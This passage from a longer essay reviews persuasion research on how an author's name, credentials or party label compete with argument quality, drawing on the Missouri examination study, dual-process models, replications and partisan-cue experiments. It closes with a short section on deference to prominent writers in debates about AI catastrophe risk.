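Selection can also work against compounding. If researchers from less prestigious universities face a higher standard early on, later committees may favor those who meet it. Voters on the mathematics forum may have favored women with high reputations for the same reason. *Early-career setback and future career impact* suggests that failure might also teach people useful lessons or make them work harder, though it may drive some out of research.

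### What one attribution experiment leaves out

An attribution experiment would measure the difference between 40 and 44 percent at one of these stages. To calculate the final ratio, researchers would also need to know how many stages there are, whether the name has the same effect at each, and how each result changes the next decision. They can't get this information by repeating the same experiment with more readers.

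Extrapolating from a single result can produce absurd figures. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, reviewers whose invitation named no author were about 2.2 times as likely to recommend something other than rejection when the paper carried Smith's name as when it carried Inoua's. If that ratio held at each of five successive stages, Smith would be more than 50 times as likely to pass them all. But few careers involve repeated comparisons between a Nobel laureate and an unknown author, and an author who passes the first few stages is no longer unknown.

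A small effect can be important in the long run but hard to detect. An experiment would need about 2,400 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 40 and 44 percent at the usual significance level. With 100 decisions in each group, it would usually miss this difference, even though the same difference repeated over five stages would leave the prestigious group with 62 percent of the places.

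## Varying source expertise and argument strength together

Every reviewer in Huber and colleagues' experiment read the same paper, so the results can't show how closely they followed its argument. The 43-point gap could have come from reviewers who would have been just as generous to Smith if the paper had been much worse, or from reviewers who would have marked a worse paper down sharply under either name.

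### An examination next year or in ten years

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was reconsidering its policies. As a cover story, they asked the students to rate the broadcast quality of a recorded policy statement. Over headphones, each student heard the same speaker argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject to graduate.

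The researchers told half of the students that the recording was based on a report by a class at a local high school, and the other half that it was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. The recording contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones of the same total length. One strong argument was that examinations had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an examination and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers also told half of the students that the changes would take effect the following year, and the other half that this would happen in ten years, too late to affect them.

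The students then rated the examination on two measures, which the researchers converted to standard scores and averaged. A difference of 1 in the table is roughly one standard deviation.

| Changes take effect | Arguments | High-school class | Carnegie Commission | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Weak | −0.58 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| Next year | Strong | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| In ten years | Weak | −0.64 | 0.25 | +0.89 |
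| In ten years | Strong | −0.12 | 0.40 | +0.52 |

Strong arguments raised support by an average of 1.1 when the examination could affect the students and 0.3 when it couldn't. The expert source raised support by an average of 0.1 when the examination could affect them and 0.7 when it couldn't. Petty and colleagues had predicted both changes. The drop in the effect of strong arguments was statistically significant (p < 0.02), but the rise in the effect of the expert source was only just significant (p < 0.05).

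Another 18 students, who heard no recording, gave opinions that averaged −0.18. Only two of the eight groups differed significantly from them, and both had heard strong arguments for an examination the following year.

With about 18 students in each group, the experiment can't establish that involved students ignored the source. A rough calculation from the published tests puts the 95 percent confidence interval for their source effect at −0.3 to 0.5. The content effect among uninvolved students is just as uncertain, at −0.1 to 0.8. (The published test of the average source effect also looks too large. The group means imply an F statistic of about 7, not 16, although that would still be significant.)

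The expert source helped weak arguments more than strong ones in both halves of the table, but this interaction was not significant either. Its average size was −0.27, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.3. Under the Bayesian model that Hahn and colleagues used, the expert source should help strong arguments more if their strength came from statistics that students couldn't check, because impressive evidence is more convincing from a source that readers trust. The experiment was too small to test that prediction.

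The students rated how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11. Crediting the Carnegie Commission raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, and strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. The students were judging the author more by the arguments than by the credentials. Readers' ratings of an author's competence will therefore depend partly on the text.

The uninvolved students could recall about as many of the arguments as the involved students could, so they had not simply stopped listening. Recall had almost no correlation with agreement. The two groups differed in how much the quality of the arguments changed their opinions.

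### Two routes or two processes

Petty and Cacioppo explain these results with the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do this take the central route and form an opinion by weighing the arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness. Distraction makes the central route less likely, while a personal stake makes it more likely. Petty and colleagues cite evidence that opinions formed by the central route last longer and predict behavior better.

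The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed the main alternative, the heuristic-systematic model, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) date to 1980. In this model, people process a message systematically when they examine its arguments and heuristically when they apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken proposed the heuristic account as an alternative to theories in which people usually think in some depth about a persuasive message.

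In an early experiment, Chaiken (1980) had a likable or unlikable communicator give participants either two arguments or six. Involved participants changed their opinions more after six arguments, regardless of the communicator's likability, while uninvolved participants changed theirs more for the likable communicator, regardless of the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that people can count arguments without thinking about them, so involved participants may have followed a rule that more arguments are better. For this reason, the Missouri recordings always contained eight arguments.

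The two models disagree most clearly about what happens to a cue when people think hard. In the simplest version of the elaboration likelihood model, careful thinking about the arguments replaces reliance on the source. In the heuristic-systematic model, people can evaluate the arguments and rely on the source at the same time. A credible source may then add to the effect of a strong argument, which Chaiken calls additivity. The arguments may also outweigh the source, as when a respected expert makes an obviously bad case, which she calls attenuation.

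Chaiken's model also includes the sufficiency principle, which is that people put in only as much effort as they need to feel confident enough for their purpose. Maheswaran and Chaiken tested this by giving people messages that either matched or contradicted what a simple cue had led them to expect. People who thought the task was important examined the message carefully in both cases, but those who thought it was unimportant did so only when the message contradicted the cue. If authors' names work in the same way, a famous author's poor paper could get a closer reading than the same author's good one, because it surprises the reader.

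The Missouri results fit both models. To tell the models apart, researchers would need to know whether an expert source still helps a strong argument when people are paying attention. The estimate of 0.03 is too imprecise to show this. Later versions of Petty and Cacioppo's model also allow a source to influence careful readers by changing how they think about the arguments, so the two models now make many of the same predictions.

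Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion follows a single route. In their view, "an expert wrote this" and "test scores rose" are both evidence, and people use whichever they have the motivation and ability to process. The Missouri students could learn about the source from a brief description, but they had to listen to a whole recording to judge the arguments. The experiment may therefore have compared evidence that was easy to process with evidence that was hard to process, rather than two different ways of forming an opinion.

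A rational reader could also produce the Missouri pattern. In the earlier example of a reviewer judging a paper, the weight on her prior expectation was w and the weight on her own reading was 1 − w. The two effects are then

source effect = w × (difference in what she expects from the two sources)

content effect = (1 − w) × (difference in quality between the two texts)

A student with no stake in the examination judges the arguments less carefully, so her reading-error variance is higher and she should give the source more weight. If the difference in expectations is 0.96 and the difference in quality is 1.26, a source weight w of 0.12 for involved students and 0.73 for uninvolved ones reproduces all four average effects. Four adjustable numbers can fit four results, so this match isn't evidence for the formula. But it does mean that relying more on the source when an issue seems unimportant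 is not necessarily a mistake.

A celebrity's endorsement is harder to defend as evidence. In 1983 Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed people a magazine advertisement for a fictitious product, with strong or weak claims and either a celebrity or an ordinary person endorsing it. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, the claims determined the attitudes of people who expected to choose that kind of product soon, while the celebrity swayed the others. Fame in another field is little evidence of whether a product works, so people who expected the celebrity's endorsement to indicate quality could rarely have been right.

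### When readers reinterpret an ambiguous argument

Careful reading does not always protect people from a source effect. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) gave people a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a source with high or low credibility. They led some people to think the task was important and others to think it was unimportant.

When the task seemed unimportant, only the source's credibility affected people's attitudes, even if the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak. When the task seemed important and the message was clear, people relied on the arguments alone if the arguments contradicted the impression given by the source. If the arguments matched that impression, both the arguments and the source influenced them, as the additivity assumption predicts.

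By contrast, when the message was ambiguous, people who thought the task was important examined it but had more favorable thoughts about it if the source was credible. The source influenced their reading of the evidence as well as their final opinion.

Suppose a report says that 12 of 20 patients recovered after taking a new drug. A doctor may think this is a promising early result if the report comes from a leading hospital, but think 20 patients are too few if it comes from an unknown clinic. Both thoughts are reasonable, and either way she would say she had judged the drug on the evidence.

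Something similar may have happened to the reviewers who were more likely to say that the data supported the conclusions when they saw Smith's name. That effect would also make it easy to count the name twice, once when reading the evidence and again when weighing the author's record. Chaiken and Maheswaran found that the source influenced people both directly and through their thoughts, as would happen with double-counting. Their result doesn't show that the total influence was larger than the source's credibility justified.

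The evidence that favorable thoughts changed people's attitudes is weaker than the evidence that the source changed their thoughts, because the researchers controlled which source people saw but not what they thought. Some people may have decided to trust the source and then thought of reasons to agree.

*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports a related experiment in which college students were put into a happy or sad mood before reading a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced sad students' attitudes more than happy students', and it biased their thoughts about the message. Because every student saw a highly credible source, the experiment could not directly measure the effect of changing the source.

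In Hahn and colleagues' energy-drink experiment, the source made a significant difference only for the middling argument. If careful readers respond to names mainly when the evidence could go either way, a researcher who tests only very strong and very weak arguments may find almost no source effect and wrongly conclude that names don't matter to these readers. Adding a middling argument would guard against this error, and many real disputes are about such arguments.

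### What makes an argument strong

Petty and colleagues chose their arguments by pretesting a large pool and looking at the thoughts each one prompted. Arguments that prompted mostly favorable thoughts became the strong ones, and those that prompted mostly counterarguments became the weak ones. The two messages did not differ in pretest ratings of how difficult, hard to follow or complex they seemed. In the experiment, students rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones at 4.5.

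This procedure can be criticized as circular. If "strong" arguments are those that people responded to favorably in a pretest, it is hardly surprising that they persuade people. In *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, Kim (2025) makes a similar criticism of the elaboration likelihood model, which defines argument quality by how an audience perceives an argument and so doesn't identify which features make the argument good.

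The objection is much more damaging to the content effect than to the interaction with personal relevance. Researchers might expect from a pretest that the strong arguments will do better on average, but they couldn't predict from it that the difference will be 1.1 among students facing an examination and 0.3 among students who will never take it. The interaction was therefore a discovery about when people respond to the features that pretest participants liked.

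Those features may not amount to good reasoning. Suppose a pretest includes the argument that graduates of universities with a final examination earn 20 percent more than other graduates. Most people find it impressive, so the researchers put it in the strong set. A careful student then rejects the argument because richer and more selective universities may be more likely to have the examination. The researchers would record her as failing to respond to argument strength, even though she assessed the argument better than the people in the pretest did.

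Researchers can avoid this by defining strength without asking whether people find the argument persuasive. One criterion is validity, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, "this university has good teachers" follows from "every university with the examination has good teachers" and "this university has the examination". Swapping the second premise and the conclusion makes the argument invalid, although the wording is almost the same. This criterion has limited use for everyday arguments, because even good ones rarely guarantee their conclusions.

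Relevance is often a better criterion. An economist's opinion is better evidence about a labor shortage than about the safety of a vaccine. Researchers can also put a known error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing control group, into one version of a text, as Okike and colleagues did with their surgical manuscript. Another option is expert judgment, which Stanovich and West used for their 1997 Argument Evaluation Test when eight philosophers confirmed which arguments were stronger. Experts can be biased too, but their opinions are not the ones the experiment is meant to explain.

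*On being drawn to different types of arguments* reports an experiment that used established criteria of sound argumentation to set the correct answers in advance. Its 249 participants made more errors when an argument's strength conflicted with their beliefs. The experiment could not have found this if it had defined strong arguments as the ones participants approved of.

In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of arguments by making some internally inconsistent. They asked 112 Americans how true they thought eight political claims were, and then showed them a 75-word argument for each one. All the evidence in the good arguments supported the conclusion, while some evidence in the middle of the inconsistent ones contradicted it. The participants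 rated from 1 to 6 how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

The good arguments scored 0.68 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 0.96). Prior beliefs had a larger effect, as ratings rose by 0.20 points for each step on the seven-point belief scale, or 1.2 points across the whole scale. There was no sign that consistency mattered more to people who agreed with the conclusion than to people who disagreed.

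The comparison between 0.68 and 1.2 depends on what the researchers chose to compare. One number reflects the difference between the most extreme believers and disbelievers, and the other reflects the difference between two versions of an argument that differ in one way. A version with a glaring falsehood might have lowered the ratings by much more. Some participants may also have rated the inconsistent argument higher because they read the contradictory evidence as a fair acknowledgment of the other side. The Missouri experiment has the same problem. Content mattered more than source among involved students for those arguments and those two sources, but a different pair of arguments or sources could reverse the result.

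Deans-Browne and colleagues mention earlier studies in which participants gave arguments that relied on an appeal to authority the lowest ratings of all, below inconsistent arguments. People who rate an explicit appeal to experts poorly may still be influenced by an expert's name at the top of the page, so these ratings can't replace an experiment that varies the named author.

The gap between ratings of strong and weak arguments was 44 percent of the scale in the Missouri experiment and about 14 percent in the one by Deans-Browne and colleagues. The comparison is crude because the topics and questions differed, but the difference is what one would expect if choosing arguments for their persuasiveness inflates the content effect. A pretest is still useful after researchers have chosen arguments by an independent criterion, because it shows whether readers can notice the difference in quality.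 The reviewers in Okike's experiment found so few of the planted errors that the errors could hardly have affected their recommendations.

### Replicating the content effect and the interactions

The largest replications in this area tested a different interaction from the one tested at Missouri. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) had compared people with high and low need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys demanding thought. Students from the top and bottom thirds of the need-for-cognition scale read strong or weak arguments for comprehensive examinations. Both groups thought the strong arguments were better, but the difference was larger among students with a high need for cognition.

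*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated this experiment with 2,365 participants, mostly undergraduates, at 20 sites in the United States and Canada. Participants again rated the strong arguments higher, but the difference was much smaller, at about 0.37 standard deviations compared with about 2.4 in the original (calculated from the published effect sizes). It was statistically significant at nine of the 20 sites. With about 118 people per site, an effect of the same size everywhere would be significant at about half of them, so this result doesn't mean the effect existed at some universities and not others.

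The replication found no sign of the interaction, which accounted for less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (p = 0.72), compared with 17 percent in the original experiment. Ebersole and colleagues had measured need for cognition with only six questions, which made the measure less reliable, but they argue that this alone is unlikely to have hidden the effect in such a large sample. Comparing only the top and bottom thirds, as the original researchers had done, didn't reveal the interaction either.

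Petty and Cacioppo responded in 2016 with a list of possible faults in the replication. In 2017, Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them by running the Many Labs 3 procedure alongside a revised one that they expected to work better. The interaction appeared only with the revised procedure.

In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) then repeated that comparison with 1,219 participants at nine sites. With the revised procedure, they found the interaction between need for cognition and argument strength (p < 0.001), but it was about an eighth as large as in 1983 by the usual measure of effect size for this kind of analysis. The revised procedure did not work significantly better than the Many Labs 3 one (p = 0.135). Luttrell and colleagues' estimates of the interaction and of the revised procedure's advantage both fell outside the new confidence intervals.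 Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues still recommend using the revised procedure with large samples in future work.

The content effect was replicated in a large study, but at a fraction of its original size. The interaction with need for cognition probably exists under some conditions, but it is so small that an experiment with 114 people, like the original, would usually fail to detect it. The failure to replicate this interaction in Many Labs 3 isn't direct evidence against the Missouri result, because experimenters can assign personal relevance, while need for cognition is a trait that people already have. None of these replications varied the source, so they don't test the source effect.

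In a 1989 meta-analysis, Johnson and Eagly argue that psychologists had used "involvement" for three different things: a personal stake in the outcome, as at Missouri, a connection to deeply held values, and concern about what others will think of one's opinion. A stake in the outcome made people more responsive to strong arguments and, less certainly, more resistant to weak ones. Involvement through values generally made people harder to persuade. Readers who care intensely about an issue therefore won't necessarily judge arguments about it on their merits.

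Prior knowledge may matter as well. Earlier tests of whether a stake in the outcome makes people process messages fairly produced "somewhat unstable results", according to *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation from Purdue University. It proposes that a stake has this effect only when people know very little about the topic, and its two experiments gave this some support. Most of the Missouri students had probably given little thought to comprehensive examinations before. A stake might instead motivate specialists who already have a view to defend it.

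Montez and Harwood (2025) also varied source and argument together in *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength*. They showed 308 people political arguments, which they had classified as objectively strong or weak, from a source in the reader's own group or an opposing one. People with more intellectual humility, meaning awareness that their beliefs could be wrong, were better at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. Participants already differed in humility before the experiment, so something correlated with it, such as education, could explain the result.

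Kim's experiment was much larger, with 1,435 participants who either read an article about the effects of climate change in Miami or were in a control group. The articles either explained how scientists had reached their conclusions or relied mainly on expert authority, and Kim credited each to a human or an AI system. This way of varying content partly avoids the circularity problem, since anyone can check whether an article explains the scientists' methods. Readers were more willing to accept articles that did so, but they didn't become more supportive of climate policy. Naming a human or an AI system as the author had no direct effect on persuasion.

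Kim also reports that readers found articles more credible when the named author was human, and that higher credibility was associated with greater persuasion. This indirect path has the same weakness as the one in Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment, because Kim assigned the author but not how credible readers found the article. The different results for acceptance and policy support are easier to interpret. A reader can agree that an article proves its point about flooding in Miami and still oppose a carbon tax, so an experiment that measured only policy support would have missed the content effect.

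## Crediting the same policy to opposing parties

In the Missouri experiment, students were told that an argument came from either a high-school class or the Carnegie Commission. Those labels differ mainly in how competent the author seems. Readers also learn from a party label whose side the author is on.

### Competence cues and group cues

A competence cue suggests that an author is more or less likely to be right. People may disagree about how much a Nobel Prize should count as evidence, but few would think worse of a finance paper because its author had won one. A group cue shows which group an author belongs to or speaks for, and its effect depends on the reader, so a Democratic label may reassure a Democrat and put off a Republican.

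When Democrats and Republicans react in opposite ways to the same author, competence may still be part of the explanation, because each group may believe its own politicians know more about economics. To separate the effect of perceived competence from that of party, researchers could ask readers how competent they consider each author, or credit a proposal to someone from the reader's own party who has no relevant expertise.

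A source's party can also affect trust in the source much more than agreement with it. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on views of a technology that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more than one from the other party, but their support for the technology was only 0.37 points higher. Among Democrats, the differences were 1.26 points for trust and 0.41 for support.

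### Welfare policies with the labels switched

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen tested whether a party's endorsement could outweigh the content of a policy. He recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who felt strongly about welfare, and told them the study was about memory. Each read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. The generous version offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition, with benefits lasting up to eight years. The stringent version offered $250 a month and partial medical insurance, with a lifetime limit of 18 months. No real program was more generous than the first or more stringent than the second.

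In the report, either 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse. The report also quoted a politician from each party. The table shows the students' average support for the proposal on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Students | Policy | Democrats support it | Republicans support it | Gain from own party's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Generous | 5.22 | 3.75 | +1.47 |
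| Liberal | Stringent | 5.70 | 2.55 | +3.15 |
| Conservative | Generous | 2.38 | 6.13 | +3.75 |
| Conservative | Stringent | 3.00 | 4.86 | +1.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh policy credited to Democrats over a lavish one credited to Republicans, while conservatives had the opposite preference.

The policy's content still made a difference, though not one Cohen had predicted. Both groups preferred the generous version when Republicans supported it and leaned towards the stringent version when Democrats supported it. Cohen suggests that people may like moderates, or may trust politicians who seem to be arguing against their own interests.

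A second experiment, with 54 liberals, tested what students would prefer without party labels. Those who saw no party information rated the generous version 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31. Others rated the generous version 3.20 when Republicans supported it and the stringent one 5.00 when Democrats supported it. In a third experiment, 31 conservatives saw both versions side by side, and their preference reversed in the same way.

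Cohen concludes that the liberals in the second experiment gave no weight to the content once they had seen the labels. But the ratings are equally consistent with their giving it full weight. Suppose Democratic support adds 1.69 points to any proposal, Republican support subtracts 1.55, and generosity always adds 1.44. Adding these effects reproduces all four averages. To test this explanation, he would have needed a generous proposal with Democratic support and a stringent one with Republican support. He left both out because he expected their ratings to be too close to the ends of the scale.

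The first experiment included those combinations. Across the two labels, liberals rated the generous version an average of only 0.36 points above the stringent one, so the labels seem to have weakened their usual preference. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published tests, runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, so part of that preference may have survived.

Another difficulty is that students may have responded to the politicians' quotes and not to the fact that their party had taken a side. In a follow-up, Cohen removed the quotes and showed 29 liberals the generous policy. Their average support was 5.20 without party information and 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it.

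### How the label changed the policy

In the fourth experiment, 49 liberal students read about a program that would provide job training and work for people on welfare. Some also read that Democrats opposed it and Republicans supported it. Support among these students averaged 3.67, compared with 4.97 among students who saw no party information. Both groups then wrote editorials that they believed would inform policymakers. Seventy-six percent of those without party information wrote in favor of the program, compared with 29 percent of those who had read that Democrats opposed it.

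The two groups also described the program differently. Some students imagined it helping poor people support themselves, while others imagined it dumping them into menial jobs. Among students without party information, 16 percent of editorials portrayed the program as stringent on balance, compared with 54 percent among students who knew that Democrats opposed it. The students seem to have used the party's position to fill in what the report left out. Both groups listed about the same number of thoughts and remembered about the same number of details, so they had not simply stopped reading.

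Their editorials also appealed to different values. Without party information, students gave similar weight to personal responsibility and to helping people in need. Those who knew that Democrats opposed the program emphasized helping people in need more. The party's opposition could reasonably make a reader suspect that the jobs were bad, but it is harder to see why it should change how much she values personal responsibility. The editorials don't prove that anyone's values changed, though, because a person writing against a program naturally picks the values that count against it.

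Cohen also gave some students scientific evidence that the program worked and others vaguer appeals to principle. Democratic opposition lowered students' ratings of the vague arguments but not of the scientific evidence, yet it reduced support for the program about equally in both groups. As in Kim's climate experiment, readers' opinion of the argument and their support for the policy did not change together.

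### What participants thought had influenced them

The students in all four experiments denied that party positions had much influence on them. In the fourth, they rated the contribution of the program's details to their opinion at 5.58 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the contribution of party lawmakers' views at 3.43. They thought those views had more influence on the average Democrat at their school (5.24) and the average Republican (5.61).

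These ratings can't be compared directly with the change in support, because a point on the influence scale is not equivalent to a point of support. A better test is whether students who saw the party's position reported more influence from it than students who didn't. They did in all four comparisons that Cohen reports, by 0.51 to 0.56 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Because the differences were so consistent, the students may have been slightly aware of the effect.

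A reader sees the text under only one name, so she can't observe how the name affects her judgment. If the name makes her imagine a program of menial jobs, she will remember disliking the jobs. She may sincerely say that the details decided her opinion, and a survey that asks readers whether authors' names influence them will then miss the effect.

### More information about the policy

John Bullock (2011) gave people more information about a policy than most earlier researchers had. According to *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, his results suggest that policy information can have larger effects than party cues when people read extensive descriptions of an issue. This counts against the idea that party labels always dominate content, though it does not contradict the average source effect that Cohen found.

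To separate party from ideology, Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used real policy statements by Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions. The people most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinions more than ideological principles do.

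The result for self-described conservatives supports that conclusion, because someone committed to conservative policies has a reason to resist a liberal one. But the result for people with little knowledge could also mean that they rely on a leader they trust because they can't judge the policy themselves. Even committed partisans don't follow a leader equally on every issue. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* reports that Trump's positions moved people less on issues they considered important.

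### A leader on one side and an argument on the other

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether knowing a leader's position makes people less responsive to arguments against it. They used 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. According to *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, an MIT IDE article by two of the researchers, more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden gave their opinions on five issues each in September 2021. Before each answer, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both or neither.

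For example, some Trump voters read about a Senate report that found waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence. The researchers expected this message to have less effect on those who also learned that Trump had endorsed such techniques.

Suppose support for waterboarding is 60 out of 100 among people who see neither the message nor Trump's position, 55 among those who see only the message, and 68 among those who see only Trump's position. If people ignore the message when they know Trump disagrees with it, support among those who see both will be 68. If they give the message its usual weight, support will be 63.

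The results followed the second pattern. Leaders' positions changed people's attitudes, often by more than the messages did, but the messages were about as persuasive whether or not people were told those positions. This held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under several additional checks. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but a reproduction can't show whether new participants would react the same way.

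Some participants probably already knew Trump's or Biden's position. If so, the leader had already influenced some of the people who saw only the message, and the experiment could have missed some of the resistance it was designed to detect. But the leaders' positions must have been new to some participants, because seeing them changed people's attitudes. The researchers also note that participants saw only the leader's position, whereas partisan media usually add reasons for it.

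The experiment shows that people can disagree with a leader's view and still support him. It did not credit the opposing argument to any party, so it does not show how people would treat the same argument from an opponent. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* describes a more direct test. Participants listened to speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Trump, or to an actor's recordings of the same speeches. The leader's identity added to the effect of the words only when the message was unexpected.

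### Policy details and extra effort

A party label might influence people because they lack information or because they don't think hard enough. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments that tested both possibilities. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not measurably do so. Thinking harder can't supply missing facts, such as how much a welfare program pays. The result for effort fits Cohen's finding that students who read carefully still responded strongly to the label.

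Tappin and McKay's finding that information reduced the effect of party cues seems to conflict with the 2023 result. If a leader's position doesn't weaken the effect of a message, the message can't weaken the effect of the position either. In the waterboarding example, Trump's position adds 8 points without the message (68 − 60) and 8 points with it (63 − 55).

The likely explanation is that the two studies gave people different kinds of information. A message arguing that waterboarding doesn't work gives people a reason to oppose it, but most already know what waterboarding is. A description of an unfamiliar welfare bill tells people what they would otherwise have to guess from the party label. Once they know the bill pays $250 a month, they no longer need to infer from Republican support that it is probably stingy.

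But information doesn't necessarily make people more independent. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a summary from an organization that supports McKay's work, notes that some people may search policy details for new signals of what their group would favor. The size of the effect also varied by issue.

### Why the party effects differ so much in size

In Cohen's first experiment, switching the party labels changed support by 2.3 points among liberals and 2.8 among conservatives, or roughly 40 to 50 percent of the scale. In the geoengineering experiment, switching the messenger's party changed support by about 4 percent of the scale.

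Cohen's labels were unusually strong. Cohen told students that nearly everyone in one party supported the proposal and nearly everyone in the other opposed it, whereas the geoengineering experiment changed only the party of one messenger. Cohen also used invented proposals, so students had no earlier opinions about them. By contrast, *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* cites research in which party cues had little effect on attitudes to abortion, an issue on which many people have already made up their minds.

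Party cues are often weaker outside experiments. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 study by Rasmus Skytte, says that the cues in real news coverage barely change most people's policy views. News reports often contain more policy information than experimental texts do, and less clear signals about where the parties stand.

### When following a party is reasonable

A voter rarely has time to read a whole bill, but she can use her party's position to judge whether the bill is likely to serve her values. Suppose her party supports 90 percent of the bills she would like if she understood them fully and 30 percent of those she would dislike. If she initially gives a bill a 50 percent chance of suiting her, her party's support should raise that to 75 percent. A voter with the opposite values could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same endorsement.

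If she then reads a detail that is three times as likely to appear in a bill she would dislike as in one she would like, her estimate should fall from 75 to 50 percent. Without the endorsement, it would have fallen from 50 to 25 percent. The detail lowers her estimate by 25 percentage points either way, much as the opposing arguments changed attitudes by similar amounts whether or not people knew their leader's position.

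People seem to use party positions as information. *What's in a Cue?* reports six experiments in the United States and Denmark in which people drew conclusions about a policy's content and consequences from a party cue alone. In three experiments reported in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found that people followed their party less when they learned that lobbyists or campaign donors had influenced its position. People who treat their party's position as a guide to what its voters want have reason to discount one taken to please donors, whereas unthinking loyalty would not explain the drop.

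In *Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024), survey participants treated unexpected support from an opposing party as a sign that a policy was good. This may help explain why the conservative students in Cohen's study liked the generous Republican policy so much, though they saw one party depart from its usual ideology rather than two parties agree.

None of this shows that people give party labels the right weight. A reader can overestimate how often her party shares her values. She can also count the label twice, as a reviewer can with a famous name, if it makes her imagine worse jobs and she then holds the label itself against the program too. Cohen's experiments can't show how much of the effect was justified, because no one can check whether an invented program would have served the students' values.

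### When an opponent's name lowers support

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In the best-known example, Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported in 2002 that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace proposal less favorably when they believed it came from the Palestinians than from their own government. The study had no unsigned version for comparison, so the gap could be a penalty for the Palestinians or a bonus for the Israeli government.

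Cohen's second experiment did include unlabeled policies. Liberal students' support for the generous policy fell by 1.55 points when they read that Republicans supported it, which looks like reactive devaluation. But they also read in the same report that only 10 percent of Democrats supported the policy, so they may have been following their own party. Cohen acknowledges that he could not separate the two explanations, and he doubts that they can be fully separated in American politics, where one party's position often implies the other's.

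Distrusting an opponent's proposal can be reasonable. In a negotiation over land and security, each side may know things the other does not and will usually offer terms that favor itself, so the fact that an opponent proposed the terms is some evidence that they are worse than they look. That evidence should matter less to a reader who understands the terms well, so a large drop in support among experts would be a stronger sign of bias than the same drop among people who have read a short summary.

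Partisan names can lower overall support. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments on COVID-19 messages in which partisan endorsers often reduced overall intention to get vaccinated. Trump's endorsement polarized responses, while expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised intentions. Perhaps a politician's endorsement made vaccination seem like a partisan issue, so the loss among the politician's opponents could outweigh any gain among supporters.

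But people don't always reject a position because the opposing party holds it. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that partisans who know their own party's view can seriously consider the other side's position, at least when they rate a policy on a continuous scale instead of choosing for or against. Dislike of the other party may explain some of the variation in how people respond. *Affect or Ideology* found that feelings about the parties were by far the most important predictor of how strongly people responded to cues from the other party, though the researchers didn't assign those feelings at random.

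## What is known about readers of AI safety arguments

Much of the debate about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe takes place on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Some of their best-known writers have argued about this for decades, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay "Argument Screens Off Authority". A reader who agrees with Yudkowsky may have been convinced by his reasons or by his reputation.

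### Deference and criticism

In 2022 Yudkowsky was telling people that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that a decent number of people had become more frightened than they needed to be, and that too much deference to highly visible figures like Yudkowsky might be an important reason. Some people might defer to him directly, and others through "deference cascades", in which they adopt the views of people who were themselves deferring. Garfinkel worried most about newcomers, who may be more inclined to defer and may not know how much opinions vary.

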